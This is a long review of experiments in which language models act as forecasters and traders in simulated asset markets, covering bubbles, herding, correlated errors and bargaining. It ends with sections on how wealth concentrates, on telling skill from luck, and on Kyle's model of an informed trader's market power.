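In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) gave these instructions to 15 language models, with six copies of the same model in each market. They ran each market 6 to 20 times and counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. The models fell into three groups.

- Five formed bubbles: OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and OLMO3-7B-Think from the research institute Ai2.
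- Seven formed no bubbles but made biased forecasts: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, Gemma3-27B, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMO3-7B-Instruct and two small versions of DeepSeek's R1.
- Three stayed at or very near 60: GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash.

The table compares them with the six groups of people in the original experiment. Overpricing is the average amount by which the price exceeded 60, as a percentage of 60.

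| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average overpricing | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half the peak price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 240% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 617% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 100% | 608% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 325% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 212% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 100% | 142% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| The seven biased models | 0% | −4% to 26% | none | none |
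| The three models near 60 | 0% | 0% to 1% | none | none |

Qwen3-14B came closest to people on most measures, but its bubbles grew more than twice as fast and took much longer to burst.

A bubble can be consistent with rational expectations. If the price is 160 and everyone forecasts 165, the formula gives (165 + 3)/1.05 = 160, so forecasts keep coming true if they raise the gap between the price and the fundamental value of 60 by 5% each period. Saxena and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap grew faster than that. It did in most of the bubbles. The exception was o3, where the gap grew faster in only one of six runs.

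One proposed explanation is that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extend a trend but don't work out the fundamental value. The best evidence comes from a single model, Qwen3-14B, which formed bubbles when its step-by-step reasoning was switched on but not when it was switched off under otherwise identical conditions. Comparing different models gives weaker evidence, because they differ in much besides ability.

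Older models had shown less variety. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes tested models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in markets where higher forecasts raise the price and in markets where they lower it. The models behaved differently in the two settings, as people do, but copies of the same model differed less from one another than people did.

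### Six different models in one market

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models into one market: Qwen3-14B, OLMO3-7B-Think, Gemma3-27B, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-3-Flash and one of the small R1 models. In markets with only one model, two of these always formed bubbles and four never did. Over 50 runs, the mixed market formed a bubble 52% of the time, stayed calm throughout 30% of the time, and was volatile without a bubble 18% of the time. In 12% of all runs, the market was fairly calm for the first 25 periods and became unstable later.

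The two models that had stayed near 60 on their own must have raised their forecasts too, because the price went well above 660. It could not have passed that level if both had kept forecasting 60, even with the other four at the cap.

A test of how such a model adapts placed one in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash both began by forecasting 60, earned little and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, by blending the fundamental value with the trend. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to discuss in its written justifications what the other participants were likely to forecast, and based its own forecast on that. Over 15 runs it earned 535.5 per period, against 320.1 for GPT-5 Mini. Knowledge of the price formula may explain some of this, because Gemini-3-Flash's justifications sometimes referred to the formula, which the instructions do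 not contain.

The better forecaster, Gemini-3-Flash, also made the swings sharper. With it in the market, bubbles took 6.1 periods to peak and 5.9 to lose half their height, compared with 6.6 and 8.6 for six copies of Qwen3-14B, and 9.2 and 9.2 for GPT-5 Mini. In this design, a trader's forecast also determines its demand for shares, so a trader that correctly forecasts a price jump adds to it.

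Participants in this market can't profit by betting against a bubble, because they hold no shares and earn only by forecasting the next price, however far it is from the share's value. In a market with trading, someone who knows the value can sell to those who don't.

### When the models trade

Henning and colleagues tested language models in such a market. Each of 20 traders starts with 100 in cash and four shares. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, cash earns 5% per period, and after 30 periods the experimenter buys back every share for 14. The expected dividend of 0.7 divided by the 5% interest rate is also 14, so the fundamental value stays at 14 throughout. The traders submit their orders at the same time, and one price clears the market.

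*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used the same starting portfolios, dividends and interest rate over 20 periods, with 14 models. Henning and colleagues call their traders "textbook-rational" and warn against using them as stand-ins for people, whereas Ouyang and Sui find their traders strikingly similar to human investors.

The two papers' figures are easier to reconcile than their descriptions, because both report the mean squared distance between the price and 14. The table gives the square root of this, which is the typical distance in units of money, for all six of Henning and colleagues' models and seven of Ouyang and Sui's.

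| Traders | Study | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Ouyang and Sui | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Ouyang and Sui | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Ouyang and Sui | 0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Henning and colleagues | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Henning and colleagues | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Henning and colleagues | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | Henning and colleagues | 2.4 |
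| Grok-2 | Henning and colleagues | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Henning and colleagues | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ouyang and Sui | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Ouyang and Sui | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 10.7 |
| People (average price of 19 markets) | Henning and colleagues | 20.7 |

Prices stayed closer to 14 with all these models than with people, but some of the models were far from rational. Henning and colleagues class Grok-2, Mistral Large and GPT-3.5 as closest to the human pattern. Grok-2's price rose and crashed, while GPT-3.5's rose without crashing. Gemini 1.5 Pro's traders let the price sink well below 14 before it recovered, which the researchers never saw in people.

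Ouyang and Sui compare language models with people by looking at how individual traders behave. After a price rise, the models forecast further rises. When the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, their forecast return was about 1.2 points higher for the current period and 6.1 points higher over the following ten periods. The models also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. They traded more shares when they disagreed more about future prices, as people usually do.

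Ouyang and Sui also find that the models show the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. This finding is less secure. Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of each trader's first four shares at 14, which is also the share's true value, so a trader who has bought no others shows a gain exactly when the share is overpriced. Anyone who knows the share's value has good reason to sell then. The researchers adjust for the traders' price forecasts, but this removes only part of the problem.

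Both teams also mixed different models in the same market. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four copies of each of their six models, and one of the three formed a bubble. In several of Ouyang and Sui's two-model markets, the mispricing was between the levels that each model produced alone. In others, it was about as large as with the worse model alone. Adding traders that would price the share correctly in a market of their own therefore does not always limit a bubble.

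### Bargaining for the last cent

Language-model traders can fail to trade even when they know exactly what a good is worth to them. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a continuous double auction modelled on one of Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments. The 11 buyers and 11 sellers each have a private value or cost between $0.75 and $3.25. In equilibrium, six units change hands at $2.00. Each model played ten sessions of five rounds, and the table shows the fifth round. Dispersion is the typical distance of trade prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

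| Traders | Trades | Average price | Dispersion | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| Smith's participants | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |

Gode and Sunder's random traders, which only had to avoid losses, achieved at least 97% efficiency in their own auctions. The gap is remarkable, even though those auctions had different values and time limits.

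The models lost these gains by holding out for a better price. Most new offers improved on the best existing one by a single cent. A round allows at most 300 turns, and closing a $1 gap between the best bid and the best offer one cent at a time would take at least 100 of them. GPT-5.4 usually accepted an offer only when the gap had almost vanished, and many rounds ended before that happened. More turns would probably have produced more trades, but people reached the equilibrium within their five rounds, so the delay is a real difference between the models and people.

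The smallest of the three models did best, which Struski and colleagues call surprising. They did not design the experiment to compare model sizes, and with only three models the ranking may mean little. The result is also consistent with near-perfect pricing in the call auction, where one calculation gives the right price for every trader. In this experiment, no trader knows the equilibrium, and each has to decide how much profit to risk for a better deal.

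### Do they follow the crowd?

Bubbles can also grow because traders copy one another. Suppose private signals about a share are right 70% of the time, and two people have already bought because their signals were good. A third person with a bad signal should still put the odds that the share is good at 7 to 3, because the bad signal cancels one good signal and leaves the other. If the price has not moved, buying is sensible. Everyone after that faces the same calculation, so the crowd can keep buying based on only two signals. If the purchases have already raised the price, there is less reason to follow them.

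*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve paper, repeated a 2009 experiment on such behaviour, with language models in place of the original 32 financial professionals. It averages the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Depending on the version of the experiment, the models followed their private signal in 61 to 97% of decisions, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their signal in favour of the trading history in 0 to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did ignore it, they traded against the trend.

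Hansen and Lee count following one's own signal as rational, but point out that the models did so too often. Earlier trades carry information, and the models sometimes lost money by ignoring it. When given guidance on maximising profit, the models followed others more often when this was profitable, though they still tended to favour their own signals.

Changing the colours of the signals had a larger effect. The original experiment uses neutral colours. The models behaved much as before when green meant good news and red meant bad, but they made very few rational decisions when the colours were reversed, even though the instructions stated what each colour meant. The models' good results therefore depend partly on instructions that match the associations in their training text.

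Other evidence suggests that models do copy. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Federal Reserve result alongside Fin-Bias, a study in which models largely repeated whatever analyst rating appeared in a company report, even a fake one. The two findings are compatible, since a model may give little weight to other people's trades and a lot to a written opinion it is given.

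### Errors in common

Traders who never look at each other can still make the same mistake, and averaging does not remove it, just as in a committee of neural networks. If the part of each order that is unrelated to the gap between price and value has variance σ², and these parts have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The variance cannot fall below the second term, ρσ², however many traders there are. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. With ten traders, the variance is then about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if their errors were independent.

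The estimate comes from seven models by Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which responded to the same 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's orders explained by the gap between price and value, then correlated what remained for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher for pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, which suggests that buying models from several companies would not remove this correlation.

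That conclusion needs care. What remains after removing the gap is not all error, because the scenarios also varied recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views, and two good models may respond to these in similar, sensible ways. Weaker models may also be more erratic, which would lower their correlation with the other models. Only about three of the 21 pairs had the same provider, too few to show that the provider is unimportant.

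In the market simulation, the traders' similar behaviour was at first an advantage. Ross and colleagues gradually replaced noise traders with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, using one model per market. The price followed the fundamental value more closely as they replaced more noise traders. In markets without noise traders, the remaining gap between price and value was about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet, on a share worth between 90 and 120. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given gap. The language models receive a signal of the fundamental value, so the experiment tests whether they act on that signal, not whether they can work out the value themselves.

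The researchers then added eight comments to every trader's information in every round. Each claimed that the signal overstated the share's value by 25 to 30% and told traders to use the lower estimate. If all the traders obeyed, a share worth 120 would trade at about 92 to 96. In markets made up entirely of language models, the average distance between the price and the true value rose to between five and seven times what it was with noise traders alone. Only 54% of Haiku's orders and 42% of Sonnet's moved the price towards the true value, whereas every order had done so when the comments were neutral.

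This is an extreme test, because the comments were unanimous and never stopped, and the traders could not check which source was right. Believing eight analysts over one signal was therefore not obviously foolish. The experiment shows why having many traders offers no protection here, because each additional trader receives the same comments and makes the same mistake. It provides less support for the paper's title, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. The link between ability and correlation comes from the separate test with 64 scenarios, and three models are too few to show that more capable models make a market less stable.

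In *TwinMarket*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how false information spreading through a social network affects a market. Their 100 investors, all running on GPT-4o, trade ten stock indices and read each other's posts on a forum. When the researchers replaced some of the news with alarming rumours and sent the altered news to the best-connected investors, the ratio of sell orders to buy orders doubled from about 1:2 to 1:1, and prices fell sharply. Yang and colleagues describe this as panic selling, although investors were placing only about as many sell orders as buy orders.

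*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that whether traders get their information independently matters more than whether they run on different models. Saxena and colleagues' mixed markets fit this view, since the traders ran on six different models but all watched the same price.

### Model, prompt and price rule

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model, and even successive versions can behave in opposite ways. In Ouyang and Sui's experiment, Llama 3.1 70B produced one of the worst bubbles, while Llama 3.3 70B priced the share almost perfectly. Models stronger than any in these experiments are now available, and the results may not hold for them. In the forecasting experiment, newer models were mostly steadier, but GPT-5.4 failed to close trades, so newer models may not improve every market.

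The prompt can matter as much. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a market with an order book and used a sentence or two to give each trader a role, such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker. One trader, told to profit from market inefficiencies, divided an expected dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5% to get a value of $28. The price was $29, so it offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50. The traders kept to their roles even when this lost them money. Depending on the mix of roles, the price converged to the fundamental value, formed a bubble or responded too slowly to news.

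A trader that follows trends because its prompt tells it to resembles the traders with hand-written rules that learning was supposed to replace. Yang and colleagues' *TwinMarket* has the same problem. Its traders grew more optimistic as prices rose, until the market crashed, whereas Henning and colleagues' traders, which also ran on GPT-4o and were told to maximise profit, stayed within about 0.9 of the fundamental value. But the *TwinMarket* traders also had personal profiles based on real users of a Chinese investment forum. One profile describes an investor who quickly sells anything that has gained more than 10%, holds on to losing investments and often ignores risk. The simulated prices had fat tails and clustered volatility, but the habits that may have caused these patterns were partly written into the traders' instructions.

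Ouyang and Sui found that bubbles shrank when prompts discouraged particular biases and grew when prompts encouraged them. They suggest that regulators could require prompts that discourage such biases. In a simulation that Vidler presented at a 2025 conference on multi-agent systems, instructions that gave the model even a slight aversion to trading stopped all trading.

The rules of the market matter too. GPT-4o Mini formed no bubble in any of its six runs of the forecasting experiment, where the price was on average 26% too high. In Ouyang and Sui's call auction, its price was typically about 10 away from the fundamental value of 14. The instructions and the number of traders also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules. But the two designs reward different things. The forecasting experiment pays traders for predicting the next price accurately, so even a model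 that knows the fundamental value has to follow the others. In the call auction, traders earn money from dividends, interest and resale, and anyone who sells above 14 and holds the cash to the end gains on average. Knowing the fundamental value is therefore worth more in the auction, and the models that could work it out and act on it kept the price at that value.

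## Does wealth end up with a few traders?

Wealth in a simulated market can become very unequal even if no trader is better than the others. Suppose every trader starts with 100 and gains or loses 10% each period with even odds. After 250 periods, the richest 1% of traders hold about 23% of all the wealth, and half of the traders have about 28 or less. Concentrated wealth therefore does not prove that the winners forecast better or had market power.

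### Three measures of concentration

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all traders are equally rich, to 1, when one trader owns everything. DeLellis, Garofalo and colleagues (2015), in *Wealth distribution across communities of adaptive financial agents*, calculate it as

G = 1 − (2/(n − 1)) · (n − Σ j·xⱼ / Σ xⱼ),

where the n traders stand in order from poorest to richest and xⱼ is the wealth of the j-th. *Kinetic modelling of economic markets with individual and collective transactions* (2025) describes the same measure using the Lorenz curve, which shows the share of all wealth that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on hold. The Gini coefficient is the area between this curve and the straight line of perfect equality, divided by the whole area under the line.

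The top share is the share of wealth held by the richest trader or the richest 1%. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of all the traders' shares. In a market of six equally rich traders, it is 6 × (1/6)², or about 0.17.

Here are two invented markets, each with 11 traders and a total wealth of 1,320:

| Market | Gini | Richest trader's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trader has 720, ten have 60 each | 0.50 | 55% | 0.32 |
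| Six traders have 220 each, five have nothing | 0.50 | 17% | 0.17 |

The Gini coefficient is the same for both markets, although only the first has a dominant trader. The top share doesn't measure how wealth is divided among the other traders. If one of the ten poorer traders in the first market took all the wealth of the other nine, the richest trader's share would still be 55%. The Herfindahl index gives almost no weight to the poor, and in the second market it would be the same without the five traders who have nothing.

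The three measures also don't reflect the overall level of wealth. In one setting of *Competition and Investment Model of Wealth Distribution* (2025), the Gini coefficient settled while the overall level of the traders' wealth kept changing. The measures don't show which traders are rich, either. If the richest trader swapped places with a poor one every day, all three measures would stay the same.

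### How far luck alone goes

The figures for the 10% game come from a standard approximation. A gain adds 0.095 to the natural logarithm of a trader's wealth and a loss subtracts 0.105, so the standard deviation per period is about 0.1003. Over 250 independent periods it grows to

σ = 0.1003 × √250 ≈ 1.59.

The logarithms then nearly follow a bell curve, which makes wealth itself lognormal. If Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable is less than z standard deviations above its mean, then

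Gini = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1 ≈ 0.74,

share of the richest 1% = Φ(σ − 2.33) ≈ 0.23.

In a bell curve, only 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Average wealth stays at 100, but a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves a trader with 1.1 × 0.9 = 99% of its money, so the typical trader gets poorer. After 1,000 periods, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.98 and the richest 1% would hold about 80% of the wealth.

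One trader can even end up with all the wealth through luck. *Limiting risk to reduce inequality* (2025) studies the Yard-Sale model, in which pairs of traders repeatedly stake part of the poorer one's wealth on a chance outcome. With even odds, the Gini coefficient approaches 1. If the odds favour the poorer trader, the coefficient settles at a lower level, and a tighter limit on the stakes lowers it further.

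Other markets limit what luck can do. In Goykhman (2017), in *Wealth dynamics in a sentiment-driven market*, 1,000 traders with no strategy place random orders for 100,000 steps. Whether they start out equal or very unequal, the wealth of the richest quarter comes to follow a Pareto distribution, in which the richest fraction x of the group holds a share of

x^((a−1)/a)

of the group's wealth. The exponent a ends up near 4. The richest 1% of all traders are 4% of this quarter, so they hold about 9% of its wealth, and less than that of the total. One set of traders started from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, which is far more unequal, and random trading made them more equal. This is probably because very rich traders place orders large enough to move the price against themselves.

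A 2004 model shows why researchers need to know how luck alone would affect wealth in the market they are studying. In *Mathew Effect in Artificial Stock Market*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues start 400 traders with 950 each. The traders buy at random, sell after a set gain, loss or holding time, and never learn. The table shows how the gap between the richest and the poorest grew.

| Step | Poorest trader | Richest trader | Gap |
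|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 793 | 1,126 | 332 |
| 1,500 | 618 | 1,452 | 834 |
| 3,000 | 371 | 1,781 | 1,410 |

Zhou and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, in which the rich get richer because their wealth gives them a larger chance of further gains. But a trader who stakes a third of 2,000 can also lose twice as much as one who stakes a third of 1,000. Zhou and colleagues also report that the gap is wider in larger markets, but luck would produce this too, because a larger group contains more extreme cases. If wealth followed the same bell curve in every market, the expected gap would be 3.7 standard deviations with 20 traders and 5.9 with 400.

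The speed of the growth is harder to explain by luck. The gap more than quadrupled from step 750 to step 3,000, while independent gains and losses of a constant size would have roughly doubled it. Some traders may have had a lasting advantage, or price swings may have grown. The paper reports no runs that distinguish these explanations. Its text gives a gap of 4,832 for a market of the same size and length.

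### Do better forecasters collect the wealth?

Economists have long argued that markets select for good forecasters. When two traders disagree, the better forecaster bets on the outcomes that happen more often, so it gradually takes the other's money. As it gets richer, its forecasts influence the price more.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied when this argument holds. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) gives two main conditions. The market must be complete, meaning traders can bet on every possible outcome separately, and good forecasters must be able to reach correct beliefs eventually.

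In their model, one of several outcomes occurs each period, with fixed probabilities qₛ. Each outcome has an asset that pays 1 if it occurs and nothing otherwise. A trader puts a fraction αₛ of its wealth into the asset for outcome s, and the asset's price is the average of these fractions, weighted by wealth. When s occurs, the ratio of one trader's wealth to another's changes by the ratio of their fractions. In the long run, the trader with the lowest value of

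I = Σ qₛ ln(qₛ/αₛ)

ends up with everything, however small its lead. I is zero only if a trader's fractions match the true probabilities.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Trader A knows this and puts 60% of its wealth on heads. Trader B thinks the coin is fair and puts 50% on heads. A's wealth relative to B's rises by 20% after heads and falls by 20% after tails. After 250 periods, A will typically be about 150 times as rich as B, but A still has about a 5% chance of being behind. After 50 periods, that chance is about 24%.

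Trader C also knows the true odds but puts 90% on heads. Its I is 0.31, compared with B's 0.02, so C loses its wealth to B even though B is wrong about the coin. Good forecasters therefore also have to bet in proportion to the probabilities, which maximises the expected growth rate of wealth.

Easley and colleagues then ask which learners survive, meaning that their share of the wealth does not shrink to zero. A learner's regret is how far the logarithm of its wealth falls below the logarithm of the wealth it would have had with the best fixed set of fractions. A learner survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's.

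Some learning methods assume nothing about the probabilities and still keep regret down to roughly ln T after T periods. A Bayesian trader instead starts with a list of possible probabilities and shifts its belief towards those that fit the results. If the list is finite and includes the true probabilities, the trader's expected regret never exceeds a fixed limit. The wealth of a rival whose regret is ln T then shrinks roughly as 1/T relative to the Bayesian's, and the rival eventually vanishes from the market even though its average regret per period approaches zero.

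If the true probabilities are not on the list, the Bayesian settles on the closest wrong ones and is the trader whose relative wealth shrinks toward zero. An error of one percentage point may reduce its relative wealth by only 0.02% per period, so it could remain rich for thousands of periods. Small random mistakes in weighing new evidence also drive a trader's relative wealth toward zero in the long run, even if the mistakes average out to zero.

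Most artificial stock markets do not meet the conditions for these results. With only one stock and cash to trade, traders cannot take a separate position on each possible outcome. When prices react to traders who are still learning, there may be no fixed probabilities to discover. The theory also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on prices.

### Neural networks against fixed rules

In simulations where trades move prices, neural networks have taken wealth from most kinds of trader with fixed rules. In *Evolving ab initio trading strategies in heterogeneous environments*, Dewhurst, Li and colleagues (2019) put between two and ten networks into each market alongside six kinds of fixed-rule trader. Two kinds traded at random. The other four followed trends, bet that the price would return to its average, made markets, or traded on a fixed estimate of the share's value.

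Each network had 383 adjustable numbers and chose whether to buy or sell, how much and at what price. After 500 steps, the program drew 17 networks at random, kept one that was usually among the most profitable, and replaced the other 16 with slightly altered copies of it. The researchers ran 24 markets at a time for 100 generations and repeated the whole process 100 times.

The first networks had random weights and lost money. The networks' average wealth then rose quickly until about generation 10 and more slowly until about generation 40, when it levelled off. Nearly every kind of fixed trader got poorer. The traders with a fixed idea of value were the most profitable at first, because together they could set the price, but they ended up second worst. After generation 30, only the trend-followers still made profits over several generations.

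Persistent price moves help to explain this. From about generation 10, the price typically strayed about 3.5 times as far in four times the time, compared with twice as far in an ordinary random walk. Trend-followers profit from such persistent moves, while traders who expect the price to come back lose money.

The networks could not take much more from the fixed traders once those had lost most of what they could lose, so the levelling off does not show that the networks had found the best possible strategy. Dewhurst and colleagues placed the networks in new markets every generation and reported average wealth for each kind of trader. Their results show which kind of strategy wins, but not whether a few networks end up with most of the money.

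Hirano and colleagues used their PAMS platform to test whether successful networks cancel out each other's profits. They filled a market with 100 traders, of which between 1 and 20 used deep learning to forecast whether the price would be higher or lower 100 steps later. A deep-learning trader traded only if its forecasts had been right more than 51% of the time on test data, and it could hold or owe at most one share. The rest followed fixed rules based on value and random noise. The researchers ran each mixture ten times and fitted these lines, where n is the number of deep-learning traders:

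average profit of a deep-learning trader = 22.5 − 0.265n,

average profit of a rule-following trader = −0.03 − 0.216n.

A lone deep-learning trader makes a profit of about 22.2, but when there are 20, each makes about 17.2. Most of this fall occurs because the total number of traders is fixed, so every extra deep-learning trader leaves one fewer rule-follower to profit from. The lone trader earns about 0.225 from each of the 99 rule-followers. If 20 deep-learning traders each earned that amount from each of the remaining 80, they would make about 18.0 each, which accounts for about 85% of the fall. Hirano and colleagues conclude that advanced traders cancel out each other's profits, but this competition can explain only the small remainder. No deep-learning trader could hold more than one share, so none could use its profits to place larger bets.

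### Pressure to keep up

Learning could also make wealth more equal, if poorer traders try hardest to improve. In a doctoral thesis, *Artificial Financial Markets*, Martinez-Jaramillo (2007) built such a market. Its traders evolve decision rules from past prices. Whenever a trader's wealth falls below the average, it looks for new rules, keeping half of its old ones as a starting point. Martinez-Jaramillo calls this the Red Queen constraint, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

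The thesis's graphs do not support its conclusion that this race leaves most traders with little and "very few agents" with most of the wealth. In the first of four market designs, the traders came to agree about the price, stopped trading and finished with almost identical wealth. In the second and third, the wealth of different groups of traders moved closer together when they learned. Martinez-Jaramillo bases the conclusion on the fourth, in which traders had different information and time horizons, but even there final wealth ranged only from about 60,000 to 180,000. If nobody is more than three times as rich as anyone else, the Gini coefficient cannot be above about 0.27, whereas luck alone produces a coefficient of 0.74 in the 10% game.

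Traders can also keep up by copying the rich. In a model by DeLellis and colleagues, 1,000 traders each start with a wealth of 100 and may stake 20% of their wealth per period on one of three investments with fixed odds. After a while, they begin to adopt their neighbours' attitude to risk. The ten richest traders copy nobody and lead up to three communities. The researchers compare two taxes that both keep average wealth at 100. One takes part of each successful trader's gains, and the other takes the same percentage of everyone's wealth.

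Under the tax on gains, the community with cautious leaders ended up with 1.40 times the average wealth, and the other two communities with 0.74 and 0.71 times. Without copying, the same groups of traders had between 0.97 and 1.01 times the average. But copying hardly changed inequality in the market as a whole, and switching from one tax to the other changed the Gini coefficient about ten times as much as copying did. The ten leaders, 1% of the traders, finished with about 4% of all wealth under the tax on gains and about 14% under the flat tax.

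The flat tax takes the same percentage from every trader, so a trader who was twice as rich as another before the tax is still twice as rich after it. The tax therefore leaves in place the inequality that the investments create. DeLellis and colleagues write that it "dramatically increases the disparity" between traders, but it can't do this directly.

Language-model traders can end up with similar wealth because they behave alike. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), another version of Henning and colleagues' study, reports that the models' final portfolios were closer to one another in value than those of human traders. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' strategies varied less. Copies of one model that value a share the same way have little reason to trade, so little wealth moves between them.

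### Testing for lasting dominance

One way to separate skill from luck is to compare groups of traders. Benink, Gordillo and colleagues (2004), in *A Study of Neo-Austrian Economics using an Artificial Stock Market*, first simulated 100 traders with the same strategy. Their profits spread out over time but formed a single symmetric hump around zero. When half of the traders instead bought far more often than they sold, the profits split into two humps, which had separated completely after 3,001 auctions. The researchers measure the difference between two groups as

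I = (E₁ − E₂)/√(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂),

where E is a group's average profit beyond what it would have earned by just holding its shares, σ² the variance of that profit and N the number of traders. In a market of equal traders, I stayed at around two or less. A value that remains above two is therefore a sign of a real difference, though not necessarily of better forecasting. The frequent buyers in Benink and colleagues profited from a price rise that their own orders caused.

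This test requires the researcher to know the groups in advance. A trader who stays richest for a long time doesn't necessarily dominate the market, because equally skilled traders can also keep a lead for a long time. If two of them play the 10% game, there is about a 41% chance that one will be ahead for at least 90% of the time. Undoing an early lead takes equally large luck in the other direction, which may not come for a long time.

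The length of a lead should therefore be compared with its length in runs where traders are equally skilled. A researcher could create such runs by randomly shuffling the forecasting programs among the traders every period, while each trader keeps its own cash and shares. The market would still contain the same programs, but no trader would keep a good one.

Suppose the richest trader in the original market leads for 200 of 250 periods. That lead is unremarkable if leaders last as long in 300 of 1,000 shuffled runs, but luck is an unlikely explanation if they do so in only five. Ranking traders by their percentage gain in separate blocks of, say, 25 periods would make the test more sensitive, because luck in one block would not carry over to the next. The changing leaders of the committee market would need the same comparison.

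In the shuffled runs, a rich trader could still place orders large enough to move the price. The test can therefore detect an advantage that comes from a trader's forecasts, but not one that comes from its wealth.

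## Can a single trader gain a monopolist's advantage?

The richest trader, the best forecaster and the trader with market power may be three different traders. A trader can get rich by luck, and a small trader can forecast better than everyone else without moving the price. A trader has market power only if it can earn more by influencing the price than by treating the price as fixed. Only market power requires a price that responds to trades, which is why experiments with the committee market could not test the claim about monopoly.

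A trader whose orders move the price can use this influence by keeping its orders small, so that the price doesn't move too far against it, much as a monopolist limits output to keep the price high. The trader can also move the price deliberately and profit from how others react.

### Why an informed trader holds back

Kyle's 1985 model shows the advantage of small orders. In its simplest version, there is one round of trading in a share that will turn out to be worth v. On average v is p₀, and its standard deviation is σv. The informed trader knows v and orders x shares. The noise traders together order u shares, which is zero on average with a standard deviation of σu. Both v and u follow bell curves and are independent of each other. The market maker sees only the total, x + u, and sets the price

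p = p₀ + λ(x + u),

where λ is the price impact of one share. The noise orders average out to zero, so the informed trader expects a profit of

(v − p₀ − λx)x.

A larger order buys more shares but raises the price of every one. Expected profit is highest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), half the order that would push the price to v.

Suppose that the share is worth 100 on average, the informed trader knows that it is really worth 110, and λ is 0.005.

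| Shares ordered | Expected price | Expected profit per share | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 102.5 | 7.5 | 3,750 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 1,500 | 107.5 | 2.5 | 3,750 |
| 2,000 | 110 | 0 | 0 |

A trader who took the price as fixed would keep buying until the price reached 110, and would make no profit.

The market maker's own reasoning determines λ. It expects to break even, so it sets the price at its best estimate of v given the total order. If the informed trader orders x = β(v − p₀), that estimate implies

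λ = βσv²/(β²σv² + σu²).

The informed trader's best choice is β = 1/(2λ). Solving the two equations together gives

λ = σv/(2σu) and β = σu/σv,

and the informed trader's expected profit, averaged over all values of v, is σvσu/2.

In the example, σv is 10 and σu is 1,000 shares, so the average profit is 5,000. If the noise traders' orders became twice as variable, λ would halve, and the informed trader would double its order and its profit. Without noise traders it would earn nothing, because its order would reveal what it knew. The noise traders lose what the informed trader gains, since the market maker breaks even. Because the informed trader limits its order, the price is also less accurate, moving on average only halfway from p₀ to v.

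Neural networks can learn this behaviour. Friedrich and Teichmann (2020), in *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model*, trained one small network as the informed trader and another as the market maker, alternating between them so that each trained against the latest version of the other. Even when the informed trader's first orders were random, both networks came close to Kyle's formulas within eight rounds of training. The informed network's training calculated how the market maker's price would respond to each change in its order, which is information a real trader lacks.

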